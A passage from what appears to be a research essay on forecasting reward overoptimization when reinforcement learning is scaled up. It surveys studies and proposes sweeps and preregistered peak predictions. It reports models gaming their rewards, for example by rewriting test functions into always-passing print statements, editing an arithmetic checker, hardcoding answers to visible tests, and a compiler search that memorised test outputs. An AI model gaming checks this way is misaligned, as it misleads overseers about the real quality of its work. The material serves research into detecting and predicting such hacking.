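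A large run can also depart from the curve without a more capable policy, simply because it makes more attempts. If an exploit appears with probability p in each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

An exploit that appears once in ten million attempts has a 0.6% chance of appearing in a run of 60,000 attempts and a 99.8% chance in a run of 60 million. Both sizes are realistic. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) trained small models for 200 steps of 256 attempts, or 51,200 in all. Xiaomi's larger model makes about 25,000 attempts per step, so it would reach 60 million in 2,400 steps.

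Doing more small runs is a poor solution, because a developer would need about 500 runs of 60,000 attempts each for a 95% chance of seeing this exploit at least once. Finding no exploit in 60,000 attempts is also weak evidence that the large run will have none. It rules out, with 95% confidence, only exploits more common than about 1 in 20,000 attempts, and an exploit at that rate would occur about 3,000 times in the large run.

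The same expression applies to best-of-n sampling. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that if two reward models track quality identically except among the top fraction δ of scores, their expected gold rewards under best-of-n can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n of the full range of gold reward. With δ at one in ten million and n at 60,000, the largest value tested in 2022, that is again 0.6%. The successful prediction for 60,000 samples is therefore almost no evidence against defects that far up the scale. Gui and colleagues advise against ever extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of samples already drawn.

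The arithmetic assumes a constant rate, but training can make an exploit more or less likely before it first appears. The algorithm also has to reinforce the exploit once it appears. Wu and Tang used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in 16 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful attempt gets a weight of 3.9. If eight succeed, each of them gets a weight of 1, and if all 16 succeed, each gets 0. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a lone exploit on a prompt that the policy otherwise fails, but doesn't reinforce exploits on prompts that the policy always solves.

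### How fast a planted exploit spreads

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports experiments with exploits whose starting frequency was known. The company asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and gave a bonus, which the prompt never mentioned, to any story containing a chosen word. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128.

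| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Every word that was not already common became more frequent. Above a starting rate of about 1%, each doubling of that rate meant a word reached half the stories three to five steps sooner. Extending this trend to lower rates predicts that "Tuesday" would reach half the stories by about step 30, but it took more than three times as long. The trend failed at a starting rate only ten times lower than that of "midnight", though in this case the exploit spread more slowly than predicted. The lowest rates are also uncertain. All six rates match whole-number counts out of 640 stories, so the rate for "Tuesday" may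 be based on a single story.

Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe. The experiment supports this only down to a rate of 0.16%, at which "Tuesday" appears in about one batch in five, so the run could find it within a few steps. An exploit with a rate of one in ten million is about 16,000 times rarer and would take 78,000 steps at this batch size to appear once on average. The experiment does measure well how long an exploit takes to become dominant after it is discovered. For most of the words this took tens of steps, far fewer than the 7,400 in the longest run by Khatri and colleagues.

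A second set of runs varied the difficulty of the stated task. The model wrote about the benefits of exercise under rules such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences, with a hidden bonus for the word "silver". When it had to satisfy every rule to earn any visible reward, which it almost never managed, "silver" appeared in half the answers after 38 steps. When the task was so easy that the model had full marks from the start, reaching that level took 47 steps in one version and 51 in another. In two versions where the visible score could still improve gradually, it took 58 and 77 steps. If all attempts earn the same visible reward, whether zero or full marks, only the bonus distinguishes them.

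Fits from small runs are harder to apply to large runs even when the prompts stay the same, because tasks of medium difficulty for a small policy may be trivial for a large one. The large policy could then increase its score only by exploiting flaws in the reward. Harder prompts can give it room to improve by doing the tasks better, but they add another difference between the large run and the small runs used for the fit.

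Attempts to block the exploit could strengthen it or make it start earlier. Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter "v", which no answer containing "silver" can satisfy, and hacking became stronger because the rule also made the visible score harder to raise. Telling the model not to write about metals moved the takeoff from step 64 to step 41, and from step 66 to step 53 in a model with 3 billion parameters.

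### Hacking that returns and hacking learned earlier

Wu and Tang studied an exploit that models found without a planted bonus. They trained Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tests their code, though the prompts never suggested it. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing all its tests.

Both models began rewriting the tests at the first step, but most attempts failed because the new tests still contained checks that the models' own programs could not pass. From about step 10 the models attempted the problems without altering the tests, with little success. After about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always succeed. The same sequence occurred with five random seeds for each model. By the end, Phi-4-mini hacked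 99.9% of test problems when it had access to the tests, and Llama hacked 78.9%. Without access, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without the loophole.

A forecast fitted to the first 20 steps would have predicted that hacking would disappear. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated from the early part of each run, and that method would miss this kind of reversal. But the whole cycle took about 50,000 attempts, so a complete small run would have revealed it.

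Whether and when the models returned to hacking depended on how much reward they got from honest work. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, although Llama did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, both models returned to hacking sooner under lower limits. A more capable policy might therefore hack less than the policies in its reference runs if it can solve the problems. This dependence on honest reward also makes it hard to apply the result from one policy to another.

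The policy's earlier training also matters. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its checker in another, and let them edit both. The proxy reward depends on whether the checker passes, and the gold reward depends on whether the arithmetic is correct. The loophole imitates test tampering documented in production training, including at Anthropic. When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat.

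For the models that had not cheated, the researchers then added a training stage before reinforcement learning, using about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the checker, including the 1.2% (fewer than 200) that passed by cheating. The models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning. Within 100 steps, several were exploiting the checker, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B ended with hacking rates above 96%. Removing the cheating examples before the added stage kept Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate near zero throughout.

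Reference runs on smaller models could have badly misled a developer here. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20% after the same preparation. But size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, while a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned to cheat without any examples. In another test, three small models trained on 2,000 solutions began hacking earlier when a larger share of those solutions (5%, 10% or 20%) were cheats. A developer who knew the share could perhaps include it in a forecast, but in this case the cheating was in data that had already passed the automatic check.

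### Heavy-tailed proxy errors

The experiments above involve particular loopholes, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) make a more general argument in *Catastrophic Goodhart* about the size of a proxy's errors. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the gold reward and X is the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Normal distributions have light tails, while Pareto and Student-t distributions have heavy ones.

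If the starting policy's proxy rewards have a heavy tail, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. It produces answers with enormous proxy rewards slightly more often and leaves the probabilities of other answers almost unchanged.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a share 1/s³ of the starting policy's answers has a proxy reward above s. Raising the share above 1,000 to 0.5% adds at least 5 to the average proxy reward and produces a KL divergence from the starting policy of 0.07 nats. Raising the share above a million to 0.0005% also adds at least 5, with a divergence of only 0.00014 nats. If the tail were light, with a share e^(−s) above s, either change would require about 5 nats. When the very high proxy rewards come from errors in the proxy, the average gold reward hardly changes, because almost all answers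 are the same as before.

Under heavy-tailed errors, proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while both d and the gold gain shrink to zero, so a small d no longer means that the policy has been only lightly optimized against the proxy. The 2022 best-of-n formula would also fail, because under it gold reward drops below the starting policy's average and keeps falling. Gui and colleagues prove that, when gold rewards are bounded and independent of heavy-tailed errors, gold reward under best-of-n eventually returns to that average and stays there.

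The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely raise both reward and divergence. The problem disappears if the reward is bounded, so the argument applies to learned reward models with unbounded scores but not to a test that returns pass or fail.

Light tails give no guarantee either. For light-tailed errors that are independent of an unbounded gold reward, Kwa and colleagues prove that gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Since gold reward fell in the 2022 experiments, they infer that the errors there probably depended on quality. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse a simple case of such dependence. Correct and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores,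 with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n helps at first and then hurts. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct score at roughly

n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

With a gap of 1 between the means and σ_c = 1, the crossover is at about 3,000 samples if σ_w is 1.25 and about 270,000 if σ_w is 1.2, so a small error in measuring σ_w would badly distort a forecast of the crossover. In both cases, accuracy peaks and starts to fall at a much smaller n than the crossover.

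Testing the heavy-tail argument requires measuring the upper tail of the proxy's errors, which takes gold labels. Researchers would sample many answers from the policy, keep those with low gold reward, and plot the logarithm of the share with proxy scores above s against s. An exponential tail gives a straight line, a normal tail bends downwards, and a heavy tail flattens out. The Hill estimator gives a second check. It averages how far the logarithms of the largest scores exceed a threshold, and for a heavy tail it settles at a steady value. Researchers would need to repeat both tests during training because the policy's answers change.

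The evidence so far favours light tails, but it comes from proxy scores rather than the errors in those scores. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 answers by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, though its scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would require over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by less than 0.03, so it was not an efficient way to reach high reward.

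Scores alone may be the wrong thing to measure. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks and tried to predict where a limit on n would help. The spread of the top scores predicted this worse than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.36, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A measure that used correctness labels for the top scores reached 0.98, but ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.97, so focusing on the top scores added little. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average. All six were on a coding task, and one involved a reward model with 340 billion parameters. The study had only 32 answers per prompt, so its data provide no information about exploits that occur in one in a million answers.

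### When abrupt changes average out

Defenders of the fitted curves can accept that single behaviours change abruptly and still expect a smooth total. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks learn skills in discrete chunks, starting with the most frequently used. If the frequencies follow a power law, the total loss also falls as a smooth power law, even though each skill arrives suddenly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work that split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

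Exploits might add up in the same way. Imagine 600 exploits, each of which works on one task out of 600, with starting rates spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a thousand to one in a billion. Each tenfold increase in attempts would uncover about 100 more, and gold reward would fall by about the same amount each time. A run of 100,000 attempts would find roughly the 200 most frequent exploits, which would be enough to forecast the rest.

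This reply holds only if there are many exploits with small, separate effects. Wu and Tang, and separately Khalifa and colleagues, studied exploits that work on every problem in the training set, so averaging over problems doesn't smooth out their effects. Hacking can also spread between tasks. After Qwen2.5-7B learned to cheat on the arithmetic puzzle, it was tested on a separate programming benchmark, where the share of its passing solutions that relied on cheating rose from 3% to 38%. It used a different trick there, hardcoding answers to the visible tests.

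*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning progresses smoothly when the training problems cover a range of difficulties without large gaps, while large gaps produce long plateaus followed by jumps. In an experiment in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), a policy stayed stable for long periods, then changed quickly once it found a better strategy.

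An average gold curve can't show whether the averaging reply is right, because the curve may look smooth until a widely applicable exploit appears. Researchers would need runs of several sizes, with gold reward and the frequency of each known exploit recorded separately for every task at every checkpoint. If the averaging reply is right, exploit onsets (the steps at which exploits pass a set share of attempts) will be scattered across a run, no single exploit will account for much of the lost gold reward, and each tenfold increase in attempts will add a similar number of new exploits. If onsets cluster across tasks, or one exploit causes most of the loss, a forecast would have to predict that particular exploit, which *SimHack* (2026) attempts to do from a few reference runs.

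## Would the curve keep its form across several orders of magnitude?

Nobody has published gold curves for a single training recipe across a wide range of policy sizes, so both sides argue from partial evidence. A sweep, a planned set of runs that differ in one setting at a time, could settle the question. It would have to span at least three orders of magnitude in training compute. Researchers would also have to leave the largest runs out of the fit and check whether the curve predicts them, because a close fit to the runs used to produce it is weak evidence that its form holds at larger scales.

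### Two laws that fit the same 200 steps

In the forecasts that Cheng and colleagues published in October 2026, the ScaleRL sigmoid (or log-sigmoid law) and a log-linear law fitted the first 200 steps of each run almost equally well. Under the log-linear law, the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. For the model trained only on mathematics, the log-sigmoid fit to scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had an R² of 0.981, and the log-linear fit had an R² of 0.982.

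The two laws' forecasts diverged only after step 200. Up to step 350, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The other run, which added 5,000 coding problems to 48,000 mathematics problems, flattened as the log-sigmoid law predicted, and the log-linear law overestimated its later scores by a growing margin. Both runs started from the same model, and the quality of the early fits did not reliably indicate which law would predict each run better.

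Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the tie. In their simplified model of training, both laws approximate the same learning dynamics over a short stretch, with an error that shrinks as the square of the stretch's width. Both laws should therefore fit early data closely.

The fitted coefficients can be just as uncertain. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, log-sigmoid fits to the same scores from the mixed run give a ceiling of 48.5% if compute is measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% if it is measured in training steps. The GPU-hour fit puts the halfway point at about 8,900 GPU-hours, roughly twice the compute used in the fit, while the step fit puts it at step 57, about a quarter of the way through the fitted range.

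The two laws for preference data that Aouad and colleagues compared would also be hard to tell apart without a long extrapolation. If √(log M) and log M curves agree at both ends of the measured range, 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ between those points by at most about 4% of the total gain. From 300,000 to 300 million comparisons, the log M curve predicts a further gain 1.11 times the gain over the measured range, while the √(log M) curve predicts 0.85 times that gain.

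### Two arms and a corner

A sweep with the necessary range could look like this, with all sizes in billions of parameters:

| Arm | Policy | Reward model | Sizes in the fit | Sizes withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 | 3 | 0.3 to 10 | 30 to 300 |
| Reward model size | 3 | 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 | 0.03 to 3 | 10 and 30 |
| Corner | 300 | 30 | none | all |

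If every run has the same number of steps and batch size, and similar answer lengths, the policy's training compute is roughly proportional to its size, so the policy arm spans a factor of 1,000. Few groups have a model family with that wide a range of sizes. The dense Qwen3 models, a common choice in open research, range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, a factor of 53. The gold model should be larger than any proxy and come from a different family, so that it doesn't share the proxies' systematic errors.

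The arms are separate because effects can cancel. If β fell by 0.05 for each tenfold increase in reward model size and rose by 0.05 for each tenfold increase in policy size, researchers who enlarged both by the same factor would see a constant β and conclude that scale makes no difference. Their forecast would fail for any developer who enlarged only the policy. Gao and colleagues held the policy constant, and they point out that an earlier study by Bai and colleagues scaled the two together. However, frontier developers may enlarge both, and separate arms can't show whether the effects are additive. The corner run tests this against a forecast that combines the trends from the two arms.

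Everything else in the recipe has to stay fixed, including the prompts, the number of comparisons, the algorithm and the KL penalty. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that training on mathematics improved performance in mathematics but had a negligible effect on other subjects, so a change in the mix of prompts could easily be mistaken for an effect of model size. The strength of regularization matters too. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories that an AI judge would prefer. Weakening the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point, by cutting its coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002, raised the highest gold rating from 357 to 1,122 on an Elo scale.

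The learning rate is harder to handle because the best value may depend on model size. Researchers could set it by a rule written down in advance, then repeat the runs for two of the model sizes at half and double that rate. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings and acknowledged that other settings might give different trends.

### Checkpoints, run length and seeds

Each run would save its weights at the same logarithmically spaced steps, and researchers would measure gold reward, proxy reward and KL divergence at each one. Comparing runs at a single checkpoint can give the wrong ranking. In one comparison by Raychev and colleagues, a policy trained against a specially trained judge reached a gold rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460. A policy trained against the off-the-shelf version of the same judge model never got as high, but it was ahead at step 460 with 542.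 KL needs equal care, because the surviving values from this study were smoothed and some came out negative, which a true KL divergence can't be.

Training has to continue well past the peak because candidate curves are hard to tell apart before it. If the two 2022 curves are scaled so that both peak at d = 1 with a height of 1, the best-of-n form becomes 2d − d² and the reinforcement learning form becomes d(1 − log d).

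| d | 2d − d² | d(1 − log d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.61 |

The difference is clearest at twice the peak distance. Since d grew roughly in proportion to steps in the 2022 runs, a run would need about twice as many steps to get there as to reach the peak.

Repeated seeds show how much of a difference between sizes is due to chance. Each seed should include a newly trained reward model and a new policy run, because both add variation. In the invented trend used earlier, α = 1 and β falls by 0.05 for each tenfold increase in reward model size, reaching 0.40 at 3 billion parameters. If β has a standard deviation of 0.02 across runs that differ only in their seeds, then with five seeds at each of the five reference sizes, the trend predicts β = 0.35 at 30 billion parameters with a standard error of 0.012. One standard error either side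 of that prediction puts the average peak between 34 and 50 nats. With one seed per size, the range is 27 to 66 nats.

A developer can usually do the target run only once, and that run has its own random variation. Including that variation widens the five-seed range to about 29 to 62 nats. More reference runs would hardly narrow the range, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the target run.

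The experiment would take 64 runs, with five seeds for each combination of sizes, or three if the policy has 100 billion parameters or more. The largest policies would account for most of the cost.

### Scoring rival curves on withheld runs

Researchers who have seen the largest runs will tend to choose a formula that fits those runs, even without meaning to. The choice of the log d form in 2022 had this weakness. In the sweep, researchers would have to fix every candidate formula and its coefficients before anyone looked at gold rewards from the withheld runs.

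The candidates should include both 2022 forms, which fitted the direct alignment results about equally well, and a curve that levels off without falling. They should also include a more flexible formula, such as the one in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which extrapolated the progress of reinforcement learning agents in the video game StarPilot. The list also needs a trivial forecast that the target run will repeat the curve of the largest reference run, because a fitted trend that can't beat this forecast has no practical value.

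*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) tests pre-training laws in two ways that would also work for reward overoptimization laws. In leave-one-out testing, the researchers drop one configuration, fit the law to the rest and measure the error on the one they dropped. Most of the dropped configurations lie between others, so this mainly tests interpolation. In the second test, they fit the law only to configurations below a compute threshold and measure the error above it. This is much closer to the situation of a developer who has to predict larger runs from smaller ones.

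The pre-training study measures error with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few outliers can't dominate the result. But this would also give less weight to the large errors produced by a sudden collapse in gold reward, so researchers should also publish the largest error in each run. They should average errors by run before comparing formulas, because neighbouring checkpoints share much of the same random variation and aren't independent tests.

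Researchers could score each formula twice on the withheld run to see whether a failure comes from its form or its predicted coefficients. They would first use the α and β predicted from the reference runs, then refit both to the withheld run. If only the refitted curve is accurate, the form has transferred but the trends used to predict the coefficients have not.

### Results that would count against transfer

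One such result is a bend in the coefficients. The fitted α or β at the withheld sizes would depart from the reference trend in the same direction at each larger size, by more than the variation between seeds. The decline in β has to slow at some size, but a bend inside the sweep would mean that developers can't use small runs to predict where. They could still use the formula to describe a finished run.

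A second decline, in which gold reward falls, recovers or flattens, and then falls again, would be worse because neither curve could fit it with any choice of coefficients. The second derivative of the reinforcement learning curve is −β/d, and that of the best-of-n curve is −2β. Both are negative everywhere when β is positive, so each curve falls ever more steeply after its peak. A second decline could realistically happen, since the models Wu and Tang trained stopped rewriting their tests and later resumed. It should appear in most seeds at a given size to count as evidence.

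The sweep could also fail to find a usable trend. If β varies more between seeds at one size than it changes across the whole reference range, the average curve may still be smooth, but nobody could forecast an individual run from it. In the invented example, β falls by 0.10 across the reference sizes, five times the standard deviation between seeds. Published overoptimization studies rarely include enough seeds at several sizes to estimate this ratio.

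If both arms pass and the corner run fails, forecasts would hold only for developers who change one size at a time.

### Existing comparisons across sizes

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that most comparisons of alignment problems across model sizes cover two to five sizes within one family. A straight line fits any two points, so two sizes can't reveal a bend. With three or four, one unlucky run can create a false bend or hide a real one.

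Raychev and colleagues come closest to the sweep described above. Using Qwen3 models, they trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against 4-billion-parameter judges, and 4-billion-parameter policies against judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their gold measure was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit users' votes on stories. Half the judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing between two stories, and the other half gave only a verdict.

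Against the reasoning judges, larger policies peaked earlier. The two smallest peaked near the end of the 460 recorded steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. The 2022 comparison implied that larger policies need more steps to peak. The results may not conflict, since the newer study used a different training method and lacks reliable KL values for locating its peaks. The newer study is still the best evidence so far that the weak effect of policy size in 2022 was not general. Against the verdict-only judges, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter policies were rated highest at steps 420 and 450, so the recorded window probably ended too early to show a decline.

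Raychev and colleagues also fitted the average of each run's five highest gold ratings to policy size, judge size and judge type. The fit has an R² of 95.2% across 16 configurations, and with verdict-only judges, each doubling of policy size adds 176 Elo points. But they fitted all 16 configurations at once, with no repeated seeds, and describe the result as a summary of this grid rather than a prediction. The fit also concerns the curve's height, not its form.

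*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers a slightly wider range of model sizes. The team trained Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward checked only whether the model had answered or refused, with small adjustments for length and repetition, and it favoured refusal. A much larger model then judged 320 test answers from each policy. The share it classed as reward hacking fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion.

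Hacking clearly became less common between the smallest model and the 8-billion-parameter one. It is unknown whether it then levelled off, because with 320 answers the last two figures each have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Despite the drop in hacking, 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were still worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning.

The trend with model size also depended on the algorithm, so a trend measured with one may not hold for another. In a stress test that heavily rewarded one stock refusal, Yao and colleagues found that the hacking rate with the DAPO algorithm fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. With RLOO, it stayed at 67–68%.

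These experiments compare models after training, so they provide no gold curves to check for the same form at each size. They also give no spread between seeds. Besides differing in size, the models were fine-tuned slightly differently before reinforcement learning, with only the 2-billion-parameter model's weights stored at reduced precision.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents built on released models. The agents wrote 30 programs, from a data parser to an operating system kernel, and could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined the same features. The gap between the two pass rates measures how far the visible score overstates the program's quality. Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, and the gap was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

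That relationship is weak evidence about scaling within one recipe, because the models come from different developers, with different training data, and some ran inside different agent software. MMLU scores also don't measure model size, and Zhao and colleagues did no training. They also fitted a trend relating the gap to the length of the reference program. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, but the R² was only 0.21, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

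SpecBench is more informative about optimization pressure. Repeated revision by the agents did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test results, and the worst cases often grew worse. In one search for a C compiler, an early candidate was a real compiler that passed 53% of visible tests and 43% of hidden ones. The search program later chose a candidate that looked up stored answers to the visible tests, passing 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. This is the same kind of failure as overoptimization under best-of-n sampling, except that it happened in one jump instead of a gradual decline.

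### Reward models that change during training

One objection to a sweep with a frozen reward model is that real developers don't leave theirs frozen. They can retrain it on fresh comparisons, which corrects some of the errors the policy has begun to exploit. A peak measured in the sweep might therefore never occur in practice.

The 2022 formula for successive reward models predicts the size of the benefit. At a given total distance d, using k reward models instead of one should raise gold reward by

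βd log k

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain from a single reward model peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5. Four rounds of retraining would add 2.5 at the same distance, more than doubling the gain. Gao and colleagues warn that the gain can't keep growing with k. Retraining also leaves the α term unchanged, so it would not remove the loss from ordinary noise in the reward model.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models 70 or 160 million, and their gold model 7 billion. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts and ended with 6,000 steps of PPO. Most settings had eight seeds. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once divergence passed about 200 nats. When each round restarted from the original policy, gold reward in the fourth round stayed positive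 even at high divergence. Some overoptimization remained in every setting, and for most methods the gains faded after three rounds.

Fading gains are consistent with the formula, because log k also grows more slowly with each round. The step from three rounds to four should add only 42% as much as the step from one to two. A more serious problem is that the most successful runs restarted from the original policy, whereas the formula assumes that each round continues from the last. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last policy, it failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. But each of those rounds ran long enough to damage the policy before the next began, so the experiment did not test the formula's case of a fixed total distance divided into shorter stages.

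The sweep could test it by adding a refreshed arm to the runs already described, which form the fixed-reward arm and supply α and β. In the refreshed arm, policies of 0.3, 3 and 30 billion parameters would train against k reward models in turn (k = 2, 4 or 8), switching at equal intervals of d and continuing from the current weights. Each reward model would learn from as many comparisons as the fixed one, all of them new. Gold reward at a given d should then rise by 0.69βd with every doubling of k. This prediction has no free coefficients, so a clear departure from it would refute at least one of the formula's assumptions.

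Refreshing the reward model also adds comparisons, and the extra data alone could improve the result. A control run would therefore train a fixed reward model on the same total number of comparisons from the start, all on the original policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues have some evidence that the freshness of the comparisons matters, not just their number. Reward models trained on only the newest comparisons, with no more of them than in the first round, still prevented most of the collapse at high divergence. Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked better still.

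## Can the peak be predicted before the run?

Even if the fitted curve keeps its form at larger scales, a developer still has to know where on it gold reward will peak. To test whether small runs can predict the peak, a developer can record the prediction, the measurement and the pass mark in a dated preregistration before anyone knows the result. The 2022 advance prediction extended a best-of-n curve to more samples from the same models. No developer has published a prediction of where gold reward will peak in a larger run before anyone has done that run.

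### How errors in the coefficients move the peak

In the reinforcement learning formula, the KL divergence at the peak is exp(2(α/β − 1)). Raising α/β from 3 to 3.3 moves the peak from e⁴ (55 nats) to e^4.6 (99 nats), so a 10% overestimate of the ratio nearly doubles the predicted divergence. To predict a peak at 55 nats to within 20%, a developer needs to know the ratio to within about 3%. Predicting the peak's location is therefore a severe test, because a wrong formula or a badly estimated trend is unlikely to come close by luck.

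The height is less sensitive, but it also magnifies errors. With α = 1, a fall in β that moves the ratio from 3 to 3.3 raises the height by 23%, from 2.46 to 3.02. If α rises by 10% instead, with β fixed, the height increases by 35%.

The peak's location is also hard to measure after the run, because the curve is nearly flat at the top. If the true peak is at 55 nats, gold reward is within 1% of its maximum everywhere from 41 to 72 nats. Random error in the gold scores could make any checkpoint in that range look like the peak, so a correct forecast might appear wrong.

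That flatness makes a wrong stopping point less costly. Let x be the distance d at which training stops, divided by the distance of the true peak. The share of the peak gold reward that the policy keeps is then

x(1 − log x)

A developer who stops at a divergence of 55 nats when the peak is at 99 has x = 0.74 and gets 96% of the peak reward. Stopping anywhere between about 35% and 220% of the true peak divergence gets at least 90%.

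The gold reward lost by stopping at the predicted peak may be a more useful score than the error in the peak's location. It measures what the developer cares about, and researchers can read it off the measured gold curve without assuming any formula. It also exposes failures that a small location error can hide. If the predicted peak is at 55 nats but an exploit makes gold reward collapse at 50, the location is wrong by only 10%, yet a developer who stops at 55 ends up with a policy whose gold reward has already collapsed.

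### What the record would contain

The following record uses invented figures, separate from the trend in the earlier examples.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference runs | Five reward model sizes from 0.03 to 3 billion parameters, five seeds each |
| Target run | Same recipe, 30-billion-parameter reward model |
| Formula | R = d(α − β log d), with α constant and β linear in the logarithm of reward model size |
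| Predicted location | 55 nats, 80% interval 37 to 80 |
| Predicted height | 2.5 standard deviations, 80% interval 2.2 to 2.8 |
| Gold measure | One gold model with frozen weights, scoring answers to 2,000 held-out prompts |
| Checkpoints | One for every 10% increase in d, from 1 to 12 |
| Rival forecast | Average peak of the largest reference runs: 41 nats, height 2.2 |
| Pass mark | Location within a factor of 1.5, height within 15%, at most 5% of peak gold reward lost, and a smaller error than the rival's on each |

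The developer first finishes the reference runs, then tests the forecast by fitting the formula without the largest size and predicting the peaks of the runs left out. The errors in this test help set the forecast's intervals. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) shows, in a simulation of pre-training data, that standard confidence intervals contain the true value less often than they should when extrapolated to larger compute. Such intervals assume that the formula is correct and the errors are normally distributed. If the test predictions miss by more than the forecast's intervals allow, the developer should widen those intervals.

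The intervals must also account for errors in α and β that partly cancel. A fit that overestimates α will often overestimate β too, which leaves their ratio closer to the truth than either coefficient. Researchers can account for this by repeatedly resampling the reference runs, refitting the formula and recalculating the peak each time. They then add the random variation of a single target run. The 80% interval for the peak's location is lopsided (18 nats below the forecast and 25 above) because the location depends exponentially on the ratio.

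Next, the record specifies how to measure the result, including the gold model version, the prompts, the sampling settings and the scale on which the starting policy's gold reward is zero. It also specifies how to estimate KL and how to locate the peak, for example by fitting a smooth curve through all the checkpoints instead of choosing the highest one. The peak counts only if gold reward is confirmed to decline at later checkpoints. With checkpoints 10% apart in d, there are about 26 between d = 1 and d = 12.

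Exclusion rules are necessary because large runs crash. The developer could allow restarts from a saved checkpoint after a hardware failure and exclude any run in which more than 10% of answers hit the length limit, since Khatri and colleagues found instability at about that level. Whoever applies the rules should not have seen the gold scores. An excluded run counts as no result. A sudden exploit is never a reason to exclude a run, because it is one way the forecast can fail.

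The rival forecast, which copies the smaller policy's peak divergence, will sometimes be hard to beat. It would have been nearly perfect for the two policies that Gao and colleagues tested in 2022. They also showed that their trends could reproduce the height of the peak for different reward model sizes, but only for runs they had already used to choose the formula.

### Sealing the forecast

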